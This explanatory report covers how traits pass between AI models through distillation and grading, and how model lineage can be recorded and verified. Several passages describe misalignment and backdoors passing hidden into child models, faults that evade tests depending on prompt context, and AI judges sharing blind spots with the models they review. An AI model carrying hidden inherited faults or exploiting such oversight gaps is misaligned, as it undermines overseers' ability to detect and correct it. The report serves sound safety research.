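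The effect seemed to need a shared starting point. GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences to copies of itself but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Training a model to prefer owls shifts its weights slightly. If a child starts from the same weights as its parent did, a small training step towards any of the parent's outputs also moves it towards the parent's other behaviour, or at least never away from it. In a model with different starting weights, the same step would have no particular connection with owls.

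Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) agrees that parent and child must start from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They found that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method known as LoRA, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the surrounding text. A child trained on the output of a parent that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, and in 13% when it began with none, compared with 9% for the original model.

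That fragility is only partly reassuring, because someone who tested the child without the standard instructions would have seen almost nothing wrong, while its users might have seen the full effect.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with both papers. They found the effect with all the weights in training, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. They counted how often a child ended up with a stronger preference than any child of an ordinary parent, and how large the increase was in those cases:

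| Parent and child (small "Pythia" models) | Runs that beat every comparison child | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point isn't necessary when the child learns from text, but in these models it makes the effect far stronger. A few of the unrelated pairs still showed large increases, up to 61 points. Most of these experiments were about favourite animals and used a model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

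Tang and colleagues also tested how numbers could carry a preference. They recorded how often the parent used each number, then made up new lists with the same frequencies in random order. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. Apparently a preference for an animal slightly changes how often a model produces certain numbers, and a child that learns to produce numbers at those frequencies acquires some of the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a direction in the parent's internal activity. Removing that direction while the parent wrote its lists stopped the trait from passing on. An overseer could use this method only after working out which trait to remove.

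*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and backdoors (behaviours triggered by a particular input) can also pass from parent to child this way, even when the child's original model had neither. A child may also acquire a trait that is close to the parent's but not the same. In an example from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the parent's favourite colour is emerald, and the child may come to favour a related colour. A developer who tests the child only for the parent's known faults could therefore miss a related fault.

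### A parent that only grades

Filtering a parent's text does not reliably stop its traits from passing to the child. A developer might try to avoid this by letting the child write its own answers and using the parent only to score them. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They made a parent misaligned by training it on one kind of harmful advice, such as bad medical tips. Parent and child started from the same well-behaved model, and the child trained only on harmless requests. They measured how often the child gave coherent but harmful answers.

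| How the parent taught the child (Llama model) | Harmful answers after training on varied everyday requests | After training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote answers to imitate | 58% | 26% |
| Wrote answers, and revealed its probability for every possible next word | 72% | 32% |
| Only scored the words in the child's own answers | 67% | 25% |

The original model gave harmful answers 7% of the time and the misaligned parent 83%. Scoring alone therefore passed on more of the fault than writing did when the requests were varied. In a similar test on another model, removing the child's harmful answers before each training step made no difference, which suggests that the parent was not simply rewarding the occasional bad answer. (The parent scored each word by how likely it would have been to write it. A parent that gives one overall mark for an answer reveals much less, so it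 might pass on less.)

Askin and colleagues also used different models to write and score the training text. In one comparison, a model misaligned in medical tutoring scored text by a model misaligned in summarising sports news, and the child gave harmful answers 52% of the time. When the two models swapped roles, the figure was 13%. The child's behaviour depended mostly on which model did the scoring, so a developer who recorded only which model wrote the text would have missed the more important parent.

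A shared starting point may also matter less when a parent model scores its child's text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed on this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated parent influenced the child more than a parent made from the child's own original model did.

Askin and colleagues also found some support for the idea of a basin. When they trained misaligned children under a well-behaved parent, all three methods brought harmful answers close to the original rate, whereas bad parents never made their children quite as bad as themselves. Correction requires this kind of asymmetry, though the researchers suggest it may exist because the original developers had given these models a lot of safety training. The faults were also new and narrow, and a well-behaved parent was available, which might not be the case in a chain where every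 system descends from the faulty one.

### Children that differ from their parents

A system can also be better than the one that trained it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They report that, with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to stick to its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, well above the model that supplied the labels. GPT-4 already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicated what the task was.

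Researchers measure this as the share of a gap:

(child's score − parent's score) / (score of a child trained on correct answers − parent's score)

If the parent scores 60%, the child 75%, and a child trained on correct answers 90%, the child has recovered half the gap. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to improve this figure. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so an overseer who approved the method based on the small experiment would have expected too much from it. This is the sort of research through which one model will influence the training of the next.

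An overseer cares about more than accuracy. A 2025 workshop paper, *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether a strong model that learns from a weaker one's labels also becomes fairer, more resistant to misleading inputs and better at protecting private data. Fairness and resistance improved markedly when the researchers trained both models to have those properties, but privacy showed no sign of carrying over. Perhaps that is because a model leaks private data that it has memorised itself, and the weaker model's labels do nothing to prevent memorising. The overseer needs to test each property separately, because a child model may inherit some of its parent's trustworthy properties and not others.

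Some traits do not carry over when one model is trained on another's outputs. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but a little further training usually brings it back, because the unlearning only suppresses it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of one that had unlearned something. The new model picked up the first one's behaviour but not its hidden knowledge, so that knowledge was much harder to restore.

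That is useful when the hidden trait is dangerous. But a good parent may also have habits that rarely show in its training text, such as refusing an unusual kind of harmful request, and a child could lose those just as easily. Because of this and subliminal learning, neither reading a parent's outputs nor knowing its character is enough to predict how its child will behave.

### Why a parent should not be the only judge

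Having a trusted system test one it trained is fast and convenient, but the test may miss errors the two share, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design had more errors in common, and the most accurate models had similar errors even when their designs differed.

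Suppose a child gets 5% of its answers wrong, and its parent would make the same mistake in 60% of those cases. Even if the parent catches all the other mistakes, it will approve three wrong answers in every hundred. An outside judge that shares only 20% of the child's mistakes and catches the rest would approve one. If the overseer accepts only answers that both judges approve, and their blind spots are unrelated, the number of wrong answers accepted falls to 0.6 per hundred. In practice the blind spots will be related, so the benefit will be smaller.

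Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how good the models were. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable, so a second developer's model may become a less independent judge as models improve.

This matters for code as well as answers. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The company says its engineers missed those bugs. But Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and it may catch fewer of the bugs in code that another copy of Claude wrote.

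### Trusting trust

Programmers have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson described altering a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run, so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have found this alteration, so he made a second one, which inserted both alterations whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and every new version the compiler translated from the clean source would still contain both.

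As with that source code, a person could read every line of the number lists in the owl experiment and find nothing wrong.

David Wheeler, a computer scientist, worked out a defence called diverse double-compiling and set it out fully in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler that does not contain the same alterations:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result contains different instructions from the suspect, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job.
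2. Use that result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the product with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is faithful to its source code and was originally built by compiling that source with itself, the two compilers should be identical. If they differ, something other than the source code has influenced the suspect compiler. The second compiler may have bugs and even hidden alterations, as long as they don't affect this translation in the same way. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

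Developers can't do the same with AI models. A compiler's source code fixes exactly what the compiler should do, so there is one right result to compare with. Two training runs on the same data normally end with different weights, even when nothing is wrong, and changing the parent model would change them much more. Even a perfect match would show only that the model came from its stated ingredients. A person can at least read a compiler's source, but nobody can read a few trillion words of training text and tell how a model will behave.

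Using a second, unrelated source still has some value. A developer could train two systems in the same way, using trainers from different companies, then compare their behaviour on many questions, including ones nobody can check. If they behave differently on a question, at least one may have picked up something from its trainer, and people would know to investigate that behaviour. Even where they agree, they could both be wrong for the same reason. The two trainers may also have learned from the same earlier model, which would make them less independent than they seem.

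## What data on training lineage would show whether trust is inherited?

In experiments, parent models have passed faults on to their children, corrected faults in them, or made little difference. Most of these experiments, though, used small models and faults that researchers had planted. An overseer would need records of many real parents and children, including later checks of both, to find out how much a trusted parent should count in a real child's favour. Existing records fall well short of that.

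### What to record

Here is an entry for an invented model that answers questions about tax law. People can check some of its answers later, when a court rules on the case.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model, developer and dates | Wren 2, from Aviary; trained January to March 2026, released in May |
| Base model (source of the starting weights) | Sparrow, an open model from another company |
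| Parent that wrote training text | Heron 3, which wrote 40 billion of the 200 billion tokens |
| Parent that graded answers | Crane 1, which graded 2 million |
| Parent that wrote code | Heron 3, which wrote 70% of the training software |
| Checks applied | Failed an honesty test, passed after two rounds of retraining on it, then passed another test that Aviary had kept out of training |
| Parents' records | Errors in 1,000 random answers that courts later settled: Sparrow 110, Crane 1 80, Heron 3 30 |
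| Child's record | 24 errors in 1,000 random answers to the same kinds of question |

The entry lists each route separately because Askin and colleagues found that the model that scored the training text could matter more than the model that wrote it. The history of checks matters too. Wren 2 passed the honesty test after two rounds of retraining on it, so that pass means little, and an analyst would give more weight to the other test.

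Both records have to cover the same kinds of question. Developers often give a new model harder work, which could make a better child look worse than its parent. Keeping the individual answers would also help, because totals don't show which errors the two models share. If Heron 3 also made 20 of Wren 2's 24 errors, Wren 2 probably learned them from Heron 3 or from a common source.

The dataset should include models that developers trained but never released. If a company discards every child model that turns out badly, its released models will all look good, whatever their parents were like.

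### Comparing children of good and bad parents

Suppose the dataset contains 40 children. Those whose parents had good records get 2.8% of their answers wrong on average, and those whose parents had bad records get 6.2% wrong. That looks like strong inheritance until we sort the models by developer:

| | Children of good parents | Children of bad parents |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 2% wrong (16 models) | 3% wrong (4 models) |
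| Careless developer | 6% wrong (4 models) | 7% wrong (16 models) |
| Both developers | 2.8% wrong | 6.2% wrong |

With either developer, a good parent lowers the child's error rate by only one percentage point. The rest of the 3.4-point gap arises because the careful developer mostly uses good parents.

The base model and the training data can mislead in the same way. An analyst could compare children that started from the same weights and trained on the same requests, but had different parents to write or grade their text. With enough models, a regression can make all these adjustments together:

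child's error rate = a + b × (parent's error rate) + developer effect + base-model effect + data effect + chance

If b is 0.3, each extra percentage point in the parent model's error rate goes with an extra 0.3 points in the child's. An analyst should estimate b separately for writing, grading and code. Child models with a parent from another company are the most informative cases, because a resemblance is harder to attribute to one company's habits. Psychologists study adopted children for much the same reason.

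Short records pull the estimate of b toward zero. Suppose parents' true error rates average 3% and typically differ from that average by about one percentage point. With 300 checks per parent, luck would typically shift each measured rate by another point. Some parents would look good only because they were lucky, and the estimate of b would be about half its true value. With 3,000 checks per parent, it would be about 90% of the true value.

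### Assigning parents at random

An analyst can only adjust for differences that somebody recorded. Perhaps the best engineers at each company get first choice of the parent models, and nobody records who worked on what. The models they train from those parents would then do well partly because of the engineers, but the regression would attribute the engineers' contribution to the parents.

A small training experiment can avoid this. Researchers could take ten parents with good records and ten with bad ones, make many copies of one base model, and randomly assign each copy to a parent for training. The training requests and the engineers would then differ between copies only by chance. If the children of good parents made fewer errors, the parents must have been the cause.

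Even this experiment would not show which quality of a good parent caused the effect, since parents with good records may also be larger or write longer answers. The experiment also needs many parents as well as many children. A hundred children of one good parent and a hundred of one bad parent would compare only two parents, whose children might differ for reasons unrelated to the parents' records. Results from small models may also not transfer cleanly to large ones, just as the training method that Anthropic's agents developed did not. Random assignment gives stronger evidence that inheritance happens, while records of real models are better for judging how much happens in practice.

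### Why forty models may count as six

Models in the same family resemble one another, so each extra relative adds less information than an unrelated model would. Let ρ be the correlation between members of a family, where 0 means they are no more alike than strangers and 1 means they are identical. For estimating an average, n models in families of m are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

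independent models. If the dataset has 40 models in four families of ten, and ρ is 0.6, that is 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about six. Adding relatives barely helps, but adding families does:

| Models | Families | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 20 | 25 |

Suppose none of the 40 children had a serious fault. If they were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of such children are seriously faulty. If they provided only as much evidence as six independent models, the limit would be nearly 40%.

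The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary by trait. An analyst would have to estimate it from the data, which is difficult with only four families.

### Predicting benchmark scores from relatives

The nearest existing research asks an easier question, which is whether a model's relatives help to predict its benchmark scores. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied 2,934 public models and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks. Their method gives each model u a list of numbers m_u and each question i a list x_i, and chooses the numbers to fit the known results:

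P(model u answers question i correctly) = σ(m_u · x_i)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The method also adds a penalty for differences between relatives:

½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²

A_uv is 1 if one of the two models came from the other by further training or merging, and 0 otherwise. The penalty keeps related models' numbers close together unless the results show that they differ, so the method can make predictions for a new, untested model. The method treats similar questions the same way.

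Tamura and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual scores:

| Method | Models from one family (Qwen 2.5-7B) | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers with family links | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Plain average of relatives' results | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Neural network given size, design and type, but no family links | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The 0.72 correlation comes from only 18 test models, so the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. It is also unclear how much the family links contributed. When Tamura and colleagues varied the strength of the family penalty a million-fold, prediction accuracy hardly changed. They take this as evidence that lineage is a robust guide, but it could also mean that the penalty did little and other parts of the method produced the gain. The plain average is clearer evidence because it uses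 only relatives' results, and across all models it did twice as well as the network without family links.

Related models in the Qwen family resembled each other more in some abilities than in others. The plain average predicted scores on multi-step reasoning fairly well (0.61) but scores on following instructions poorly (0.18), apparently because further training changes instruction-following more than reasoning. If further training also changes honesty easily, a parent model's record would be a poor guide to the honesty of models trained from it.

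Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, estimated how closely models are related without using any documents. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the beginnings of lines of mathematics or code, and recorded how each model continued them. They found that 128 beginnings with 32 continuations each were a good compromise between cost and precision. If P₁(a|g) is the probability that model 1 continues the beginning g with a, the similarity of two models is

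S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

with each sum running over all beginnings and continuations. S is 1 if the models continue every line with the same probabilities, and 0 if they never give the same continuation. With the mathematical lines, this recovered the known family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B.

Yax and colleagues then used the similarities to predict the open models' scores on six benchmarks. They fitted the predictor on all families but one and tested it on the one left out, so it couldn't just learn each family's typical score. The average correlation was 0.68, so the similarities explained about half of the variation in scores.

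But models can produce similar output without sharing ancestry. Three groups of models from different developers, OPT, Pythia and one version of Falcon, came out close together on Yax and colleagues' measure, and the researchers point out that all three had trained on versions of the same collection of web pages. The measure therefore doesn't separate shared ancestry from shared data, as a study of inherited trust would have to.

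Of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring honesty, because it tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) looked at 17,500 relatives of Mistral 7B, only 300 of which had a TruthfulQA score. They estimated a model's score by averaging the scores of its nearest relatives, and report that this worked surprisingly well. But every question in TruthfulQA and the other benchmarks has a published answer. A model could inherit its parent's knowledge of those answers and still mislead people on questions they can't check. A child model that picked up an unwanted trait through subliminal learning might also score exactly as expected.

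### What public records contain

Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, lets developers tag a model with the one it came from and show whether they trained the older model further, merged it with others, compressed it or attached an adapter, a small add-on. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually had more similar descriptions than a parent and its child did. The comparison covers details such as licences and languages, not behaviour, but it suggests that models with the same parent can resemble one another because their developers made similar changes.

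These trees have large gaps. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent, though some of the others presumably have none. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the pages that describe each model, are shorter and more often automatically generated further down the trees.

Researchers can fill some of the gaps from other files. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combines configuration files with model cards and finds a possible starting model for 93% of the language models it covers, although these candidates still need validating. The text of the cards is less reliable on its own. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), the text contained the right base model in 54% of the 2,055 cases once the structured parent field was removed.

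Even a complete set of these trees would cover mainly weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) comes closest to recording the other routes. It describes ModSleuth, an AI system that reads a model's papers, model cards and code, lists the models and datasets that influenced the model, and then repeats the process for each one. Starting from four unusually well-documented models, ModSleuth found 1,654 links that a second check confirmed. Only 28 passed through weights, while 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data.

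One of the four, SmolLM3, was trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A small model trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3 had selected the pages. SmolLM3's model card does not mention Llama, so a reader would have to read two more documents to discover Llama's indirect role.

ModSleuth finds only links that developers have disclosed somewhere, so the true number is higher, especially for closed models. Nobody knows how many links it misses, because the researchers spent many hours tracing a single model by hand and could not finish. It also uses Claude both to find and to confirm links, so an error made in both steps could get through. To study inherited trust, the dataset would still need to include how much each parent model influenced its child, and records of both models' answers that were later checked. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), which starts from 83 training datasets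 and maps how datasets derive from one another, could supply more of the links.

At least three quarters of the links for each of the four models led to another organisation's work, which should make it easier to separate a parent's influence from its developer's. But the same few parents recur. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen models had directly shaped the training of 167 other models and datasets, and Llama models 157. Four families that had all learned from Qwen's output would provide less evidence than four unrelated ones.

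A more standardised record is the AI bill of materials. Software companies already use bills of materials to list a program's components, so that they can find every product affected by a faulty component. The AI version adds information such as training datasets, licences and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score, which doesn't measure whether the entries are true, was 54 out of 100. Basic identifying fields were always present, but the bills contained under 20% of the information that belongs in a model card, and only 39% listed any training datasets.

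### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) goes further than most voluntary records. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must name any model on the market whose output it used to create training data. It must also give some information about any unreleased models it used for this, including its own. These requirements cover distillation and grading by AI during training. A company that modifies someone else's model must also name the original if the original is on the EU market.

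The template leaves out the use of AI to clean or enrich data, so developers would probably not have to list the model that selected pages for FineMath. They also don't have to report how large each influence was. They report the total quantity of training text in one of three ranges, and the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Because the template covers training content, it does not require developers to report how much of the training software an AI system wrote. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

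California's law AB 2013 requires much less. It has been in force since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets and disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation". They don't have to name the model that generated the data, so an analyst could learn that a model probably had a parent, but not which one.

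### What closed developers keep back

Outsiders generally can't find out which unreleased models wrote or graded a closed model's training text, or in what amounts. They also rarely learn how many candidates the developer discarded, or how often the released model failed a check before passing. Even METR, which saw some of Anthropic's internal evidence on AI research, could not publish most of what it found informative.

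Developers who withhold this information usually cite trade secrecy, which is a good reason for some of it. A rival that knew the exact mix of training text and graders could avoid months of expensive experiments. The European Commission accepted this argument when it chose not to require developers to disclose the exact mix. The argument is weaker for the names of parent models, which reveal much less about how to build a model, and weaker still for error rates.

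xAI cited trade secrets in a legal challenge to California's law. The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* reports that commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think this argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply. Their compliance counts against xAI's argument, but the law requires so little disclosure that complying with it doesn't show that fuller disclosure would be harmless.

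Developers may also have a reason for not disclosing a model's parents that they are less likely to give. The Llama 3 licence prohibits using the model's output to improve most other large language models, so a company that published a full list of parents might be admitting to a breach. This reason is understandable, but an overseer should not give it much weight.

A confidential arrangement could meet the legitimate concerns. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden suggests outside auditors and good whistleblower policies as ways to make a company's account of its training believable. An auditor could collect full lineage records from several companies, run the comparison of good and bad parents, and publish only the estimate of b and its margin of error. Several companies would need to take part, because all the models from one company may count as a single family.

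## Can a model's claimed training history be verified?

An auditor who collects lineage records still has to check whether they are true. A company might hide a parent model, or it might not know that its base model had a parent. In our invented example, the record for Wren 2 lists Sparrow as its base model, Heron 3 as a source of text and code, and Crane 1 as its grader. Researchers have good tests for claims about starting weights and promising ones for training text, but grading and software are much harder to trace.

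### Comparing outputs

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a child tends to continue a sentence the way its parent would. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a test that anyone who can send prompts to the models can run:

1. Choose many short random prompts with no obvious next word. ("To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue it with "be".)
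2. Give them to the suspected child, its supposed parent and several unrelated "control" models, and record the first token that each model produces.
3. Calculate how often the child agrees with each of the others.
4. Conclude that the child descends from the supposed parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose Wren 2 agrees with Sparrow on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. A gap that wide would almost never occur by chance, so the test would support the claim that Wren 2 came from Sparrow.

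Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs that the test flagged were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real pairs (its recall). Precision would be much lower for an auditor who screened a large collection for the few children of a rare parent. For example, if a test found 85% of real children and wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models, 94% of its flags would be correct in a collection of 1,000 models where half were real children. If only 20 were, it would flag 17 of them along with 49 unrelated models, and only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

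A model can also have several ancestors, for example if its parent was fine-tuned from another model. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidates and test whether the one closest to the model is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. With enough prompts, and under some statistical assumptions, the list should include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. In one experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. However, the other 48 candidates were unrelated models picked at random, and a real pool would contain close relatives that are harder to rule out.

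A more serious problem, which Yax and colleagues also encountered, is that models can resemble each other because they learned from the same data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this effect. They gave 32 open models 250 fixed prompts, listed the 20 most likely next tokens for each, and calculated how much each pair of lists overlapped. They then subtracted the overlap between answers to different prompts, which reflects only shared vocabulary.

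| Relationship between the two models | Average overlap | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top two rows are based on only three pairs each, but Wu and colleagues found similar overlaps between models that different organisations had trained on the same collection of text. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high score whether two models share weights or only training data.

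The fingerprint is better at narrowing a search than at identifying the exact starting model. For five models with known starting points, it ranked the true one first or second out of 33 candidates every time, but first only once. When the researchers removed the true starting model from the list, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases. An auditor who forgot to include Sparrow might therefore mistake another model from the same developer for the starting point.

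### Comparing weights

If both sets of weights are available, an auditor can compare them directly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the fact that most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Multiplying a block's output weights by its input weights gives a square table of numbers, M. Training tends to build up the diagonal of M in every model of this type, related or not, so they subtract that part:

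R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. They then measure how similar R is in the two models and average over all the blocks. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

To disguise a copied model, someone could reorder and rescale its internal units, which changes the weights but not what the model does. These changes cancel out in M, so the score stays the same.

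In two sets of small models, the largest with about 30 million parameters, the score perfectly separated 51 related pairs from 46 unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, pruned and compressed versions, and one set also included versions with a merged adapter. In a test with public models, the score also separated three relatives of Meta's LLaMA-2 from seven models with the same design but separate training. The method classifies two models as related if their score exceeds the highest score among independent models. With n independent models for comparison, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 / (n + 1). Seven models therefore guarantee only that the chance is no more than one in eight, and an auditor would need 19 to guarantee a limit of 5%. The actual risk is probably much lower, given how far apart the scores were.

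The test requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't show which came first. It also counts a distilled model that started from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, and nine of the 46 unrelated pairs were like this. That is correct as far as weights go, but if Aviary, Wren 2's developer, denied using Heron 3 at all, comparing their weights would appear to support the denial, even though Heron 3 had written some of Wren 2's training text. This matters because, through subliminal learning, a model can pick up its teacher's faults from text alone.

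### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids the problem of shared data. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, and models derived from them inherit this pattern. The title compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment that someone has scraped and written over but that still shows traces of the older text.

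Suppose Sparrow's developer shuffled its training data and recorded the order. The developer can measure the probability Wren 2 assigns to a sample of those passages and check whether passages later in the order tend to get higher probabilities. If Wren 2 is independent of Sparrow's training run, order and probability should be correlated only by chance. This holds even if Wren 2 was trained on the same passages, because their order would have been different. The random shuffle plays the same role as random assignment in an experiment, so the developer can calculate exactly how likely a false alarm is.

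Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries.

They can also work from text alone, without access to the suspected child. One method retrains copies of the parent on the last part of its data, perhaps 1%, in new random orders, then checks whether the original predicts the text better than the copies do. It needs a few hundred tokens. Another method takes less compute and looks for phrases that match the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens.

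The main obstacle is getting the order of the training data. Pythia's and OLMo's developers publish it, but most companies don't even publish their data. A company could run the test privately on a suspected copy of its model, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's account of the order.

### Rebuilding a family tree

Most of these tests show that two models are related but not which is the parent. The direction matters when an auditor finds a fault in one model and wants to know which others inherited it. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) use the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's examples, and that models later fine-tuned from it keep most of the gain.

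Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on tax questions to make model A, then fine-tunes A on chess to make model B. B fits both tax and chess examples better than the base model does, but it improves on A only in chess, which suggests that A is its immediate parent. A fits the chess examples worse than B does, so B is unlikely to be A's parent. The method scores each possible parent-child pair in this way and picks the tree with the highest total score.

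On 25 trees, most with seven models, the method found the right parent 74% of the time when it could use the actual training examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven. If errors were independent, an auditor tracing a fault back two generations would get both steps right about 55% of the time.

The experiment was also easier than most real cases. The researchers knew the original base model and every task, had every model in the tree, and fine-tuned on one task at a time, always with the same settings. They excluded merged models, which have several parents. The method works without access to the weights, but it needs the probability that a model assigns to a chosen answer, which many commercial services don't provide.

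### Finding the model that wrote the training text

To check a claim about distillation, an auditor needs to identify the teacher, the model that wrote the training text. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that looking for similar answers was unreliable. Grammatical patterns worked better, identifying the right teacher at a rate well above the 20% expected from guessing, but with a lot of room for improvement.

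Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, improved on this by comparing the child with an earlier version of itself. Let ℓ be how surprising a model finds a piece of text, on average per token. A candidate teacher's score is

ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(child)

averaged over many of the candidate's answers. Suppose Heron 3's answers have an average surprise of 1.40 for Sparrow and 1.15 for Wren 2, while another candidate's go from 1.30 to 1.25. Wren 2 has moved much further towards Heron 3, which is therefore the likelier teacher. Looking only at Wren 2's surprise would be misleading, because some models write text that every model finds easy to predict.

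The method gave near-perfect results on 19 small models the researchers had distilled themselves, and it picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven public models they tried. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of three teachers. But when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. This limitation is serious because many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

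Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder than picking the most likely one. It requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the teacher. On the 19 distilled models, decisions were right 83% of the time when the threshold came from other models distilled from the same teachers, and 61% of the time when the teacher was new.

An earlier version of the child isn't always available either. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a method that needs only text. SCOUT replaces words with their parts of speech and counts sequences of three to five, such as "determiner, adjective, noun". It then checks whether the child's patterns are unusually close to those of one candidate parent, allowing for how close the candidates are to one another.

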